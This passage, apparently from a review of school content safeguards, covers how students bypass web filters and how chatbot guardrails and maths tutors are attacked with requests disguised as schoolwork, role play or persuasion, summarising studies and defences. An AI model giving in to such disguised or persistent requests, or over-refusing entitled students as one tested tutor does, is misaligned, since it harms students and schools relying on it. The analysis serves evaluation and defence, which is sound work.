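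The first method uses proxy frameworks, which are packages of free, published code that contain most of what a proxy needs. Students no longer have to write code or know how a proxy works to set one up. They can also put the same proxy at many addresses. *Content filtering is facing an existential problem*, by Lightspeed's competitor Securly, reports that one proxy server typically sits behind dozens of interchangeable addresses, so blocking one achieves little.

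In the second method, students use AI to build a website with plausible lessons. They wait for the filter company to categorise it as educational, then replace the lessons with a proxy or games. Some sites keep the lessons and have a hidden control that reveals the proxy or games. The trick depends on the weakness that the District Court identified in 2002, when it found that companies seldom rechecked pages they had categorised. AI has mainly made the disguise easier to make. Writing a convincing algebra site by hand would have taken more effort than most students would put into playing games in class.

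Securly describes the same disguise and adds that the school's log will show only a visit to an educational site. The two companies compete, so their agreement is some evidence that disguised sites are real. It is weak evidence of how widespread they are, because both companies benefit if schools are worried. Lightspeed's second article, *How Students Bypass School Web Filters in 2026*, draws on comments from people at a company webinar who had found proxy pages in their own reports under the category "Education", but people who attend a webinar on stopping bypass probably have more of a problem with it than most.

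Lightspeed's third method is to put a page containing hundreds of games on a service that teachers also use for class websites. The school can't block the whole service without losing the class websites, and software that looks for proxies won't detect the page because it doesn't use one. Securly also advertises a feature against games that students have saved as files on their laptops. These games may not need a web request.

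Roberts and colleagues wrote that every method of circumvention hides the destination of the traffic, its content, or both. That describes proxies and VPNs well, but a page of games hides neither. The filter relies on something other than what is on the student's screen, and all of these methods use an address that it has no reason to block. An anonymiser's address is one that nobody has listed yet, a cloud server's belongs to a company that the school can't reasonably block, and a fake algebra site was given a good category that no longer fits it.

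The fake algebra site is probably the closest thing in the history of filters to a trojanised prompt, since both make something forbidden look innocent. But the site's disguise can be complete, because the lessons that the filter company checks and the games that the student plays are on separate pages. A student who disguises a request to a chatbot has to leave enough of its meaning for the chatbot to answer it, so the guardrail always has something to detect, even if a simple checker may miss it.

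### From the network to the student's screen

Filter makers have moved towards running filters on the laptop itself because encryption hid most of what a network filter could read, students began taking school laptops home, and a page's address no longer reliably showed whether its content was acceptable. In EdTech Magazine's *New Tech Helps Schools Defend Against Student-Built Proxies* (2025), Tyler Shaddix, a co-founder of the filter company GoGuardian, advised schools to look at "the actual behavior and content" on a website instead of its domain.

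Lightspeed's new detector, which was available to some customers in May 2026, is a browser extension that runs beside the ordinary filter. It searches a page's code for traces of known proxy frameworks and checks for other signs, such as the rows of tiles typical of a games page. It repeats the scan as the page changes, to catch a site that swaps its lessons for games. The extension uses layered rules rather than a large AI model, and the company reports that it runs on Chromebooks from 2019 without slowing them noticeably. Securly's software examines a suspicious site several times, as a student would encounter it, and then looks for other sites built on the same foundation.

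A classroom chatbot has to receive a student's message in readable form to answer it, so it already has the access that filter makers have spent two decades trying to get. A student can't use a VPN or an encrypted address to hide the message from the vendor's guardrails. Most of the methods students have used against web filters worked by keeping the filter from reading something, so they are poor guides to how students will get past a chatbot, and the disguised sites are a better guide.

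However, a filter that reads the whole page can still misjudge what the page is for. Lightspeed concedes that a significant share of what its detector reports in the first weeks is legitimate traffic that resembles a bypass. It advises schools to run the detector for at least two weeks without blocking anything, then turn on blocking where mistakes would do the least harm. Neither Lightspeed nor Securly says how many disguised sites its software misses. The best outside testimony is from Susan Uram, director of educational technology for the public schools in Rockford, Illinois, who told EdTech Magazine that her district's AI-based filter had stopped things that "would have gone right by traditional filters". This is one customer's account, and a district can count only the bypasses that its software detects.

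Detection by known traces shares some of the weakness of a blocklist. A framework that nobody has examined yet may not match any rule, much as a new address didn't match any entry in 2002. Rewriting a framework is harder than registering an address, so the rules should last longer than a blocklist entry. But only a few capable programmers need to rewrite it if everyone else can copy the result.

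## Prompts that disguise a forbidden request as schoolwork

A chatbot's guardrails can check everything a student types, so a student who wants something forbidden has to make the request look acceptable. Schoolwork provides many acceptable reasons to ask about unpleasant things, since students study wars, poisons and extremist propaganda and write stories about crime. A trojanised prompt uses one of these reasons to disguise a forbidden request, which may come only after several harmless messages.

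There is a little evidence that real students do this. Khoo and colleagues, who wrote the MinorBench questions, also read what students had typed to two teaching chatbots, including 282 prompts from one science class and 26,525 from a tool that several teachers used. The unsafe prompts they describe are mostly blunt questions about sex or crime. But students who asked about crimes typically asked how to commit them legally, and two students asked for sexual material as a story or a haiku, which the chatbot wrote. It's hard to tell whether the haiku was a disguise or what the student wanted. The logs had no student IDs, so we can't tell how many students tried this.

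The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reports in *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025) that researchers posing as 13-year-olds easily got past the refusals of ChatGPT, a general chatbot, by saying the request was for a friend or for a presentation. The group also found that 53% of 1,200 replies were harmful, but that figure covers every reply in the test, so it doesn't measure how often the excuse worked.

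### An experiment that contacted no chatbot

The experiment that looks closest to the question comes from a 2025 paper that also proposed a detector called TrojanPromptGuard. The paper describes 500 trials on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models that have long been superseded. Half of the design used the voice of a confused child asking moral questions, and the other half used a literary exercise that escalated from message to message. Each trial had a low, medium or high risk level. For each group of trials, the paper reports how often the prompts got past the guardrails and how often moderation flagged them.

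The paper's numbers are slightly inconsistent. The text gives a bypass rate of 50% for high-risk prompts, but the high-risk trials in the table add up to 71 bypasses in 154, or 46%. A figure caption also contradicts the table. The paper then reports a chi-square test, which checks whether differences between groups are larger than chance would produce, and which found no significant difference (chi-square 0.450, p = 0.93). But that test included the low-risk trials, which did not differ because none produced a bypass. Testing only the four high-risk groups, one for each pairing of model and disguise, gives a chi-square of about 6.2 on 3 degrees of freedom and a p-value of about 0.10. Taken at face value, that would be a weak hint that the model or the disguise mattered.

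The paper's appendix undercuts all of this, because its code for a 500-trial experiment never contacts GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or any other model. Under a comment that reads "Generate synthetic data", the code randomly assigns each trial a model, a disguise and a risk level. It then draws the outcome at random, with probabilities that depend on the risk level but not on the model or the disguise. A high-risk trial has a 50% chance of a bypass and a 20% chance of a moderation flag, a medium-risk trial has a 15% chance of a bypass and a 10% chance of a flag, and a low-risk trial has no chance of either.

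This would explain why the 50% in the text matches the setting in the code, and why the low-risk trials produced no bypasses, since the code doesn't allow any. The 71 bypasses in 154 trials are an ordinary result when the expected number is 77, and the slight difference between the four groups is noise. Anybody who ran the code again would get a different table, because it fixes the starting point of only one of its two random number generators. The published rates were assumed rather than measured, unless the researchers also ran trials on real models and left that code out.

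The paper prints some replies that it treats as unsafe, but they include an ordinary safety warning and a harmless piece of satire. No students took part. The paper still contributes the idea of two disguises, which should be tested. TrojanPromptGuard, a prototype meant to detect disguised prompts automatically and limit the damage, should be tested too. The paper doesn't evaluate it, so whether it would catch anything is unknown.

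### Questions with no disguise

MinorBench provides a baseline because its questions are the kind a child might ask openly. Some are innocent questions about dangerous activities, such as letting a dog pull a skateboard by a rope tied to the dog's collar. When the instructions said only that the chatbot was a teaching assistant for children, five of the six models refused fewer than 10% of the questions, and the sixth, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, refused 29.4%.

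The rule against answering anything irrelevant to the maths lesson was the most effective wording for the other five models, as it was for GPT-4o-mini. With it, five of the six models refused between 76.6% and 97.0% of the questions. They refused at least 96% of the questions about sex, but only 62% to 94% of those about physical danger. Khoo and colleagues suspect that training covers common dangers but doesn't generalise well to the odd situations children invent.

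The added reminder about safety and age lowered the refusal rates of the other five models, as it had for GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI's o3-mini had the largest drop, from 76.6% to 44.1%. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, which counted any reply that engaged with the question as a failure. If the reminder led a model to answer gently instead of refusing, that reply would have counted as a failure even if it was careful and sensible.

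The success of the relevance rule is a poor guide to how a chatbot will handle forbidden requests disguised as schoolwork. The rule works because the chatbot only has to judge whether a request is about maths, which is easier than judging whether it is harmful. A student can try to pass this easier test by turning the forbidden request into a word problem, which makes it relevant to the lesson. MinorBench doesn't test such requests, so its 97.0% result is weak evidence of how a chatbot would handle them. A history or English tutor can't use so narrow a rule, because almost any human misdeed might be relevant to the lesson.

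### Disguised requests put to real models

Park, Han and colleagues (2026), in *EduZone*, ran the kind of experiment that the TrojanPromptGuard paper appears only to have simulated. They combined 13 ways students and teachers use chatbots with 17 curriculum topics and 28 kinds of harm, from self-harm to ghostwritten essays, and used votes from three language models to remove implausible combinations. This left 2,639 scenarios. The researchers then had Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, with its safety filtering switched off, play the student or teacher. For each scenario, they gave it the harmful intention and told it to write messages that fitted the schoolwork without making that intention obvious.

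The attacks came in three forms. In the first, the attacker sent one message. In the second, it followed a script of at least five messages that approached the forbidden request gradually. In the third, it could send up to five messages and wrote each one after reading the chatbot's last reply. An attack succeeded if a reply fulfilled the hidden intention, even if the chatbot attached a warning.

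On average across ten models, the single messages succeeded 29.9% of the time, the scripted conversations 38.3%, and the adaptive conversations 53.6%. A conversation counted as a success if any of its risky messages worked, so some of the rise from one message to five would have happened even if gradual escalation had no effect. The difference between the scripted and adaptive conversations is more informative, because the adaptive attacker had no more messages and still did better by 15 percentage points. A student who reads a refusal and tries another angle is doing the same thing, though probably less persistently.

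The overall success rate of 40.5% combines very different harms. The rate was highest, at 80.3%, for academic misconduct by students, which mostly concerns work they should have done themselves. Attacks seeking harmful content, such as instructions for something illegal, succeeded in 33.3% of cases, with rates of 19.7% for sexual content and 41.3% for help with hacking and malware. The 33.3% figure is therefore more relevant than the overall average to whether a disguise will get dangerous material out of a chatbot. Persistence made the most difference for harmful content, hate speech and privacy violations, where success rates were three to five times as high in adaptive conversations as in single messages.

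Results also varied widely by model. The guardrails of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna failed in 7.3% of single messages and 16.6% of adaptive conversations. Those of Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, failed in 50.2% and 80.5%. Six of the ten models were open models of modest size, and the researchers switched off the step-by-step reasoning that some models can do before they reply, so the averages probably overstate the risk from the best current products.

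Gemini 3.5 Flash also judged the replies, although it was one of the ten models under test. Its verdicts agreed closely with those of two people who labelled 200 replies. The bigger concern is that it may not make a convincing student. More than half of the 13 uses are for teachers, and a language model produces fluent, plausible messages that few 13-year-olds would bother to write. EduZone measures how well these models resist a competent adversary in a school setting. Most students are less competent, but they can copy prompts from someone more skilled.

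### Newer models and finished products

EduZone's attacks succeeded 55.7% of the time against GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI released in 2024, and 11.4% of the time against GPT-5.6-Luna. So the same company's models can improve greatly within two years, but the improvement isn't steady. Herlin reports in *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* that KORA, a project that measures how safe chatbots are for children, found a gain of nearly 40 points from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, then a drop in the next two releases, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4.

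*Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) tested 13 models on invented conversations with teenagers. Even the leading models, which had good average scores, gave some replies that earned negative scores.

Schools mostly buy finished products rather than bare models. In KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most*, an AI system playing a child held 1,144 conversations with 11 apps, and KORA graded 47% of them as failing. The apps built for school did better than the companions and general assistants. Across the apps, resisting role-play tricks, which closely resemble the literary disguise, was less closely associated with safety than refusing to flatter the child. Eleven apps are too few to rank these behaviours with confidence, and most of the failures KORA describes came from ordinary chat without tricks.

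### Sounding like a child

The evidence mostly suggests that models are less indulgent with a child than with an adult, whereas the confused-child disguise depends on them being more indulgent. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) gave 13 models 500 questions, each in three versions. One version gave no sign that a child was asking, one added details that suggested a child, and one stated in the model's instructions that the user was a child aged 7 to 11. Another model graded the replies from 1 to 5 on qualities such as safety, tone and suitability for the age. The childlike details raised the score by 0.89 points on average, and the explicit instruction raised it by 1.67. Herlin found much the same with older children included. All of KORA's 32 models did better when they were given the child's age, by 26 points on average.

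In Arif and colleagues' test, the childlike details made the tone of the replies more suitable, but they reduced the share that enabled or escalated something unsafe only from 13.5% to 10.2%. Most of the improvement in the scores came from other changes, such as simpler explanations and better advice about finding a trusted adult.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (2025) seems to contradict this. It tested models in 1,200 conversations with simulated children and found that every model became less safe as the children got younger. The paper discusses "accidental jailbreaks", in which a trusting child gets harmful content from a chatbot by innocently asking again and again. The two results may be compatible, because Arif and colleagues held the question fixed and changed only the signs of age, whereas a simulated younger child also asks different questions and reacts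 differently to the answers. When Arif and colleagues ran their own conversations, in which a simulated child kept asking innocent follow-up questions, reply quality also dropped, by as much as 0.96 points.

A childish voice probably does little by itself to get a student past the guardrails, but the persistence that goes with it does help. The voice should matter even less in a school product, because the vendor's instructions can give the students' age before anyone starts typing.

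### What a separate checker can detect

Park and colleagues also tested, on a sample of 260 scenarios, whether added defences could stop the disguised requests. Some defences were separate programs that check a message, such as Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. Others were extra instructions to the model. The researchers tested Llama Guard and ShieldGemma twice, first as supplied and then with a written list of the harms that matter in schools.

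| Defence | Harmful content | Academic misconduct | All harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5% | 53.8% | 41.8% |
| Check for unusual wording | 31.2% | 52.5% | 40.7% |
| Llama Guard | 20.5% | 50.5% | 34.5% |
| Llama Guard with the list | 17.6% | 25.9% | 19.6% |
| ShieldGemma | 20.8% | 53.8% | 35.6% |
| ShieldGemma with the list | 3.3% | 16.9% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 6.4% | 39.9% | 23.5% |
| Instructions: you are an educational assistant | 28.4% | 48.0% | 37.9% |
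| Instructions: the same, with safety rules and the list | 14.1% | 32.5% | 23.0% |

The percentages are the share of attacks that still succeeded. The check for unusual wording measures a message's perplexity, or how badly a language model predicts its text. It can catch attacks that contain strings of gibberish, but it was nearly useless here because a request disguised as schoolwork reads as fluently as an ordinary homework question.

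Park and colleagues conclude that general defences transfer poorly to schools. This holds for academic misconduct, where ShieldGemma as supplied stopped no attacks, but less so for dangerous material, where Qwen3Guard cut the attack success rate from 31.5% to 6.4% without the list. The sample contained only attacks, so a checker that blocked every message would have cut the success rate to zero, and we can't tell from the table how many honest questions each defence would have blocked.

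Another detector was tested on messages from real users, though they were medical students. In *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) at the University of Cincinnati used 2,302 prompts that students had sent to a chatbot that plays a patient for practice. Their system scores each message for professionalism, medical relevance, ethics and distraction from the task, then uses the four scores to predict whether the student is trying to derail the exercise. On 281 messages not used in training, the best version caught 50 of 61 attempts and wrongly flagged 17 other messages.

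The detector let through some students who politely asked the chatbot for the answer they were supposed to work out, because their wording was professional and relevant. All four scores describe how a message sounds. A well-disguised request sounds appropriate, so a detector that relies on them will mainly catch students who haven't tried to disguise what they're asking for.

### A layered guardrail, stage by stage

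Fei, Guo and colleagues (2026) built and tested the Educational Guardrail System (*EGS*), which surrounds whatever model a school uses with three stages.

The first stage checks the student's message, starting with a list of about 20,000 keywords that includes altered spellings. The researchers ranked each keyword by dividing the odds of finding it in an unsafe message by the odds of finding it in a safe one. EGS blocks any message that contains a top-ranked keyword. A small language model then reads the remaining messages one sentence at a time, estimates the probability that each sentence is harmful, and scores the message by the highest probability. EGS blocks a message that scores above 0.92 and passes one that scores 0.04 or less straight to the chatbot.

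Every message in that wide middle range goes to the second stage, where another small model sorts it into one of seven kinds of risk, such as bullying or dangerous substances, or into a harmless category. EGS then gives the chatbot extra instructions for that kind of risk, covering what to refuse, what danger to explain and what safer help to offer. The third stage checks the chatbot's reply in blocks of 512 tokens as the chatbot writes it, and stops the reply if any block looks harmful.

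The researchers tested the whole system with 801 harmful prompts written for educational settings. The chatbot complied with 34.67% of them without EGS and 2.13% with it. A stricter automatic judge gave the worst possible safety score to 65.87% of replies without EGS and 35.60% with it. EGS helped by both measures, but the two judges evidently apply different standards for what counts as complying, perhaps because a reply can decline politely, explain the risk and still contain the information. A school that saw only the 2.13% figure would expect far more protection than the stricter judge found.

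The researchers also attacked the system with programs that use one language model to keep rewriting a harmful request until another accepts it. The strongest program succeeded 74.25% of the time against the unprotected model and 6.23% against EGS. When the researchers switched on one stage at a time, the first did best on plainly harmful messages but was weaker against rewritten ones, where the second gave the main protection. This makes sense because a rewritten request no longer contains obviously bad words, so warning the chatbot about the general danger is more useful than continuing to search the message for a reason to block it.

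The first stage of EGS may miss a trojanised prompt if a student spreads the request over several harmless-looking sentences, because it scores each sentence by itself. The third stage checks each block of the reply separately, and Fei and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss harm that depends on the wider context. They report that EGS is already used in a working product, but their experiments involved no students.

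### Hidden destinations and hidden purposes

A proxy hides where a request is going, while a prompt disguised as schoolwork hides what the request is for. The destination is a network address, so a filter company that discovers it can add it to a list. The list may be incomplete or late, but a correct entry is correct for every student who tries that address.

A message doesn't show why the student sent it. One student may ask how a wartime poison worked because an essay is due, and another may ask in the same words because the subject is exciting or for some worse reason. A list of forbidden messages would block both or neither. A vendor can block one wording of a disguise, but students can phrase the same excuse in many other ways, so the fix may not last long.

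A list can still cover purposes by describing them. Park and colleagues' list of school harms consists of descriptions, and ShieldGemma let through about a third as many attacks with it as without it. Unlike with a blocklist, the checker has to interpret each description and decide whether a message fits, so it can misjudge a message even when the list is complete.

A guardrail can also avoid the problem by judging the reply instead of the request. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) grades chatbots this way. Its 500 prompts cover risks to children, and some present the request as fiction, professional work or computer code. The researchers told the automatic judges to give no credit for such framing if the reply still contained harmful content that somebody could act on. A manipulative message to a child is just as usable if the person who asked for it claimed to be a novelist.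 By this standard, seven leading models failed on between 2% and 58% of the prompts, so at least one of them responds safely to most disguised requests of this kind. People can still disagree about which replies meet the standard. When a second parent graded replies to 30 of the prompts, the two parents agreed on whether the reply was acceptable only 78% of the time.

Judging the reply works when the content would be dangerous for anyone to have, but not when the content is harmless and only the use is forbidden. A good essay on the causes of the First World War looks the same whether a student wants an example to learn from or something to hand in, and neither the prompt nor the reply shows which the student intends. This is probably part of why misconduct by students had the highest success rate of any category in EduZone.

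Disguises for dangerous material will probably work less often as models get better at recognising what their replies would let someone do, although the setbacks in KORA's scores suggest progress will be uneven. A more capable model won't necessarily do better with the essay, because it needs information from outside the conversation. A teacher has that information and could in principle tell the chatbot which assignments are due that week.

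## Getting a tutor to give the answer

A maths problem set by a teacher is easier to protect than an essay, because the vendor can give the tutor the problem and its solution in advance and so knows exactly what the tutor must withhold. Researchers can also measure leaks by looking for the solution in the tutor's replies, as several teams did in 2026. Most of the tutors they tested gave the answer to a simulated student who pushed in the right way, but fairly simple defences stopped most of the leaks.

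### What happens when a tutor just answers

The best evidence that withholding answers matters comes from a randomised trial of nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues reported it in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), which a journal published in 2025. About fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 each had four 90-minute maths sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked through practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

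The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions, which differed only in the practice period. One group had its textbooks and notes. Another also had GPT Base, a chat program that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and was instructed to help with the current problem and do as the student asked. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but was also given the correct solution and a list of common mistakes, and was instructed to give hints without the full solution.

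On the practice problems, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the textbook group, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the textbook group. The GPT Tutor group scored 0.004 lower on a scale from 0 to 1, where the textbook group averaged 0.321. The standard error was 0.013, so this difference is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a loss as large as the GPT Base group's is unlikely.

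When Bastani and colleagues repeatedly asked GPT Base for the answers to the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. The researchers found no evidence that its logical errors on a practice problem lowered scores on the matching exam problem, as they might have if students had learned wrong methods from it. Students most often just asked GPT Base for the answer, and the researchers conclude that students copied it without learning the method.

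GPT Tutor had both the correct solutions and an instruction to withhold them, while GPT Base had neither. The trial therefore can't show exactly how much of the protection came from withholding, though the finding about errors suggests that most of it did. Students also misjudged how well they had done. Those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they had.

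### Six kinds of pressure

In *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026) tested how well such an instruction holds up when a student tries to defeat it. They took 240 word problems from GSM8K, a widely used collection of school maths problems, 60 from each of four difficulty bands. They gave each tutor the problem, the answer, an order never to reveal the answer and a warning that the student would try to persuade it to do so.

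A simple rule searched each message for the answer's digits, and a language model then judged whether a match gave the answer away. In the first experiment, the simulated student sent messages the researchers had written in advance, regardless of the tutor's replies. The messages applied six kinds of pressure. The last column shows the share of conversations in which the tutor gave the answer, averaged over six tutors.

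| Kind of pressure | What the student does | Answer leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual manipulation | Invents a situation in which revealing the answer seems necessary | 74% |
| Interpersonal influence | Uses friendliness and trust | 67% |
| Request shaping | Rewords the request so that answering seems reasonable | 66% |
| Intentional wrong answer | Offers a wrong answer to provoke a correction | 64% |
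| Direct request | Demands the answer | 50% |
| Emotional threat | Expresses distress or urgency | 47% |

The 50% average for direct requests combines two very different groups of tutors. Demanding the answer worked 58% to 80% of the time on four of them, but only 11% of the time on Llama-8B, a small model from Meta, and 6% on Qwen-32B, a larger one from Alibaba. Contextual manipulation got the answer from Qwen-32B in 71% of conversations, so a teacher who tested that tutor only by demanding the answer would wrongly think it almost never gives answers away.

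Three of the six tutors were models that other researchers had trained specifically for teaching, and they did no better overall. One of them, TutorRL-7B, leaked the answer in 75% of conversations, the same as Qwen-7B, the ordinary model used for comparison. TutorRL-7B took longer to leak it, about eight messages instead of six. Another, SocraticLM, usually leaked it after two or three.

### Simulated students who solve the problem instead

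Prewritten messages can't respond to the tutor, so Zhao and colleagues also built simulated students that could. The simplest was a small language model instructed to get the answer out of the tutor. It succeeded in 4% of dialogues with Qwen-32B, 10% with Llama-8B and 14% with Qwen-7B, the three general-purpose tutors. In 61% to 75% of dialogues, the simulated student came up with the answer itself, often by following the tutor's hints.

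The paper's formal description includes the correct answer in the student's instructions, so some of these students may have simply repeated it. But with Qwen-7B as the tutor, the student produced the answer in 47% of dialogues on the hardest problems and 78% on the easiest, which suggests that many of them were solving the problems. Presumably training a language model to be helpful also makes it cooperate with a tutor, even when it is instructed to cheat.

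The researchers then trained the same model on simulated conversations about 1,000 other problems, in which the student used all six kinds of pressure. The trained model solved the problem itself in only 2% to 4% of dialogues, and it got the answer from Llama-8B in 34%, Qwen-32B in 70% and Qwen-7B in 82%. The subtler kinds of pressure mattered most against Qwen-32B, where a student trained only on those three succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 24% for one trained only on demands, emotional threats and wrong answers.

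Qwen-32B leaked the answer least often of the three tutors with the untrained student, but it leaked in most dialogues with the trained one. A vendor could therefore test a tutor with an untrained student, accurately report a leakage rate of 4%, and sell a product that gives the answer to most students who know how to ask. A school that sees a leakage rate should ask what kind of student the vendor tested with.

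The trained student didn't need much knowledge of maths. With small changes to its instructions, it also got answers from Qwen-7B in 88% of dialogues about multiple-choice questions in subjects such as law and philosophy, and 88% of dialogues about programming tasks.

### Two defences and a stronger model

Zhao and colleagues tested two defences. In one, the tutor has to reason about how to guide the student before it writes a reply. In the other, a second program checks whether the reply contains the answer, and if it does, a third program rewrites the reply before the student sees it. The table shows how often each tutor gave the trained student the answer.

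| Tutor | Instructions only | With a checker | With reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 82% | 61% | 38% |
| Llama-8B | 34% | 6% | 3% |
| Qwen-32B | 70% | 4% | 3% |
| Qwen-72B | 80% | 8% | 8% |

Both defences almost completely stopped three of the four tutors from leaking the answer. Qwen-7B, the smallest, still leaked it in 38% of dialogues with the better defence. The researchers think either defence works well only when a model is capable enough to reason about its reply or to rewrite it without the answer. Without a defence, Qwen-72B leaked more often than the smaller Qwen-32B.

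The checker's result may be slightly inflated, because the paper appears to use the same judge to catch leaks during the conversation and to count them afterwards. A leak the judge missed would reach the student and not be counted. Reasoning first doesn't have this problem, and it worked at least as well for all four tutors.

The researchers also ran the trained student against OpenAI's GPT-5, which had only its ordinary instructions. GPT-5 gave the answer in 4.58% of cases, which would be 11 of the 240 problems. It is now more than a year old, and the other tutors are older, so none of these rates describes the best current products. But they show that a stronger model with only instructions can do about as well as some weaker models with a defence.

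Small models may also improve with better training. Shao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Scaffolding Collapse in Socratic Tutors via Representation Alignment*, studied tutors that start with guiding questions but abandon them under pressure. They trained Qwen3-8B on pairs of replies, one that kept guiding the student and one that didn't. The training also penalised the model if its internal representations of the two kinds of reply became too similar. In conversations of up to 16 turns with a simulated attacker, the trained tutor still failed 32% of the time, on average after more than nine turns. The 32% includes failures such as explaining too much or not correcting a misconception, so it isn't directly comparable with the leakage rates above.

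### Giving answers only to students who know the material

These tutors were all supposed to withhold the answer from every student. But a student who has already learned the method may only want to check a result, and a series of guiding questions wastes that student's time. *SHAPE* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from a separate team led by a different Zhao, proposed a rule for deciding who should get a direct answer.

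The rule uses a map of 211 linear algebra concepts that shows which concepts depend on which others. The tutor may give the answer only if the student has mastered every concept the question requires, including everything those concepts depend on. Otherwise, it should ask about a missing concept that the student is ready to learn. For example, if a student who understands dot products but not projections asks for the projection of one vector onto another, the tutor should ask a question about projections.

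The team combined 1,786 questions with different patterns of student knowledge to make 9,087 student-question pairs, and tested models on a random 200 of them. Each test consisted of one message. One attack, refusal suppression, forbade the tutor to refuse, ask questions or give partial help. The other, role play, gave the tutor a new identity whose only job was to produce answers. The table shows how often each model correctly withheld the answer from a student who hadn't mastered the material. The last column gives the result for whichever attack worked better, after the team added the defence described below.

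| Model | No attack | Refusal suppression | Role play | Worse attack, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 90% | 74% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94% | 32% | 24% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 17% | 4% | 77% |
| Qwen3-80B | 99% | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

GPT-5 was again the most resistant, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also among the leading models of 2025, gave the answer to most students who used role play. So a more capable model isn't automatically better at withholding answers. Some of the high scores without an attack are also misleading. Qwen3-80B withheld the answer from 99% of the students who shouldn't have had it, but it over-blocked, giving the answer to only 1% of those who should have.

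A single role-play message got the answer from GPT-5 about 26% of the time, while the trained student in the other study got it less than 5% of the time with a whole conversation. The subjects and attacks were different, but the tutors' instructions may matter too. The maths tutors were told never to reveal the answer. The linear algebra tutors could reveal it to students who knew the material, so a student could argue for the answer by claiming to know the material, as the sender of the role-play message did.

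The SHAPE team's defence stops the tutor from deciding whether the exception applies. A language model breaks the problem into steps and matches each step to a concept on the map. An ordinary script then compares those concepts with the student's record and sends the question either to a program that answers or to one that teaches. Without an attack, every model with the defence gave the answer to every student entitled to it. The average exchange used about 20% more text.

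The defence did almost nothing for Qwen3-8B, which still gave the answer under attack 99% of the time. The script can correctly choose the teaching program, but that program also reads the student's message, so a weak model can still do what the student asks. The defence also relies on the school knowing exactly which concepts each student has mastered, and it doesn't allow for partial mastery. In practice a tutor would have to estimate mastery from past work, and would sometimes get it wrong. Each test had only one message, so we don't know whether the defence would work against a student who keeps trying.

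### Why checks can work better than a blocklist

Students can invent new ways of asking for an answer as easily as they can put proxies at new addresses, but a checker that reads the tutor's reply only has to recognise the answer, which stays the same however the student asks. In the maths study, the checker worked against a student trained to use six kinds of pressure, and it should work about as well against a new kind.

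The vendor can also leave the decision to withhold an answer to software that doesn't read the student's messages. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) describes a tutor built this way for two university programming courses. The tutor has eight levels of help, from simple encouragement to a complete solution. Before each reply, an ordinary program uses the student's record, but not what the student wrote, to set the highest level allowed. Another program removes solution code from the reply, and a language model checks risky replies without seeing the student's message. A student can still persuade the tutor to write the answer, but that persuasion doesn't work on the programs that check its replies.

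Pisan's tutor met all four of its targets in tests with scripted students. One target was to stay within the allowed level of help at least 95% of the time under pressure. Pisan lists some leaks that the code detector will miss, such as a solution written in plain prose or in a different programming language. The detector does catch one trick from the tutor's real logs, in which a student talked the model into encoding the answer so that it didn't look like code.

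A better model or checker also protects every student as soon as the vendor installs it, while a new blocklist entry blocks only one address. I therefore expect vendors to do much better against this kind of bypass than filter companies have against proxies, at least if they use reasonably strong models. Blunt attempts should mostly be the first to fail, since even some older tutors resisted them.

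The argument depends on the checker having the answer in advance. If a student pastes in homework that the teacher never loaded into the tutor, the checker has to work out the answer, or at least recognise that the reply contains a complete solution. An essay has no single answer to look for. This may partly explain why attempts at academic misconduct usually succeeded in EduZone, while a defended maths tutor leaked the answer only 3% or 4% of the time.

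### Hints that give the answer away

A tutor can avoid stating the answer and still leave the student with almost nothing to do. In one conversation, GPT-5 told the simulated student that the answer lay in a narrow range, such as between 9 and 11. Zhao and colleagues didn't count this as leakage, because GPT-5 hadn't stated the answer. GPT-5 therefore gave answers away somewhat more often than the reported 4.58%, but Zhao and colleagues didn't assess the quality of hints, so we can't tell how much more often.

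Programming tutors can leak a solution in pieces. In the same study, the tutor often began with guidance, moved on to outlines and code fragments, and finally joined the fragments into a working program. Each step looked like a reasonable amount of help. A check that detects only complete programs would trigger at the last step, after the student had already seen most of the program.

Pisan found that fixing one kind of excessive help exposed the next. Once the tutor stopped giving whole solutions, tests showed that it was naming the exact bug in a student's code. After that was fixed, it was citing more facts than the student needed. A stricter checker can prevent all of this, but it will also reject useful hints. To limit these false alarms, Pisan let the checker send back for rewriting no more than 5% of replies to students who were honestly asking for help.

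The Turkish trial suggests that hints can leave students too little to work out for themselves, even when a tutor mostly behaves as intended. GPT Tutor more than doubled students' practice scores, but they did no better on the exam than students who had only had books, so a low leakage rate doesn't prove that students are learning. GPT Tutor's instructions allowed it to reveal the next step if a student needed it and told it to confirm a correct answer. A student could therefore get through a problem one step at a time without being able to solve the next problem alone. The study didn't test this explanation, and the students may just have needed more than four sessions.

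### Whether real students would keep trying

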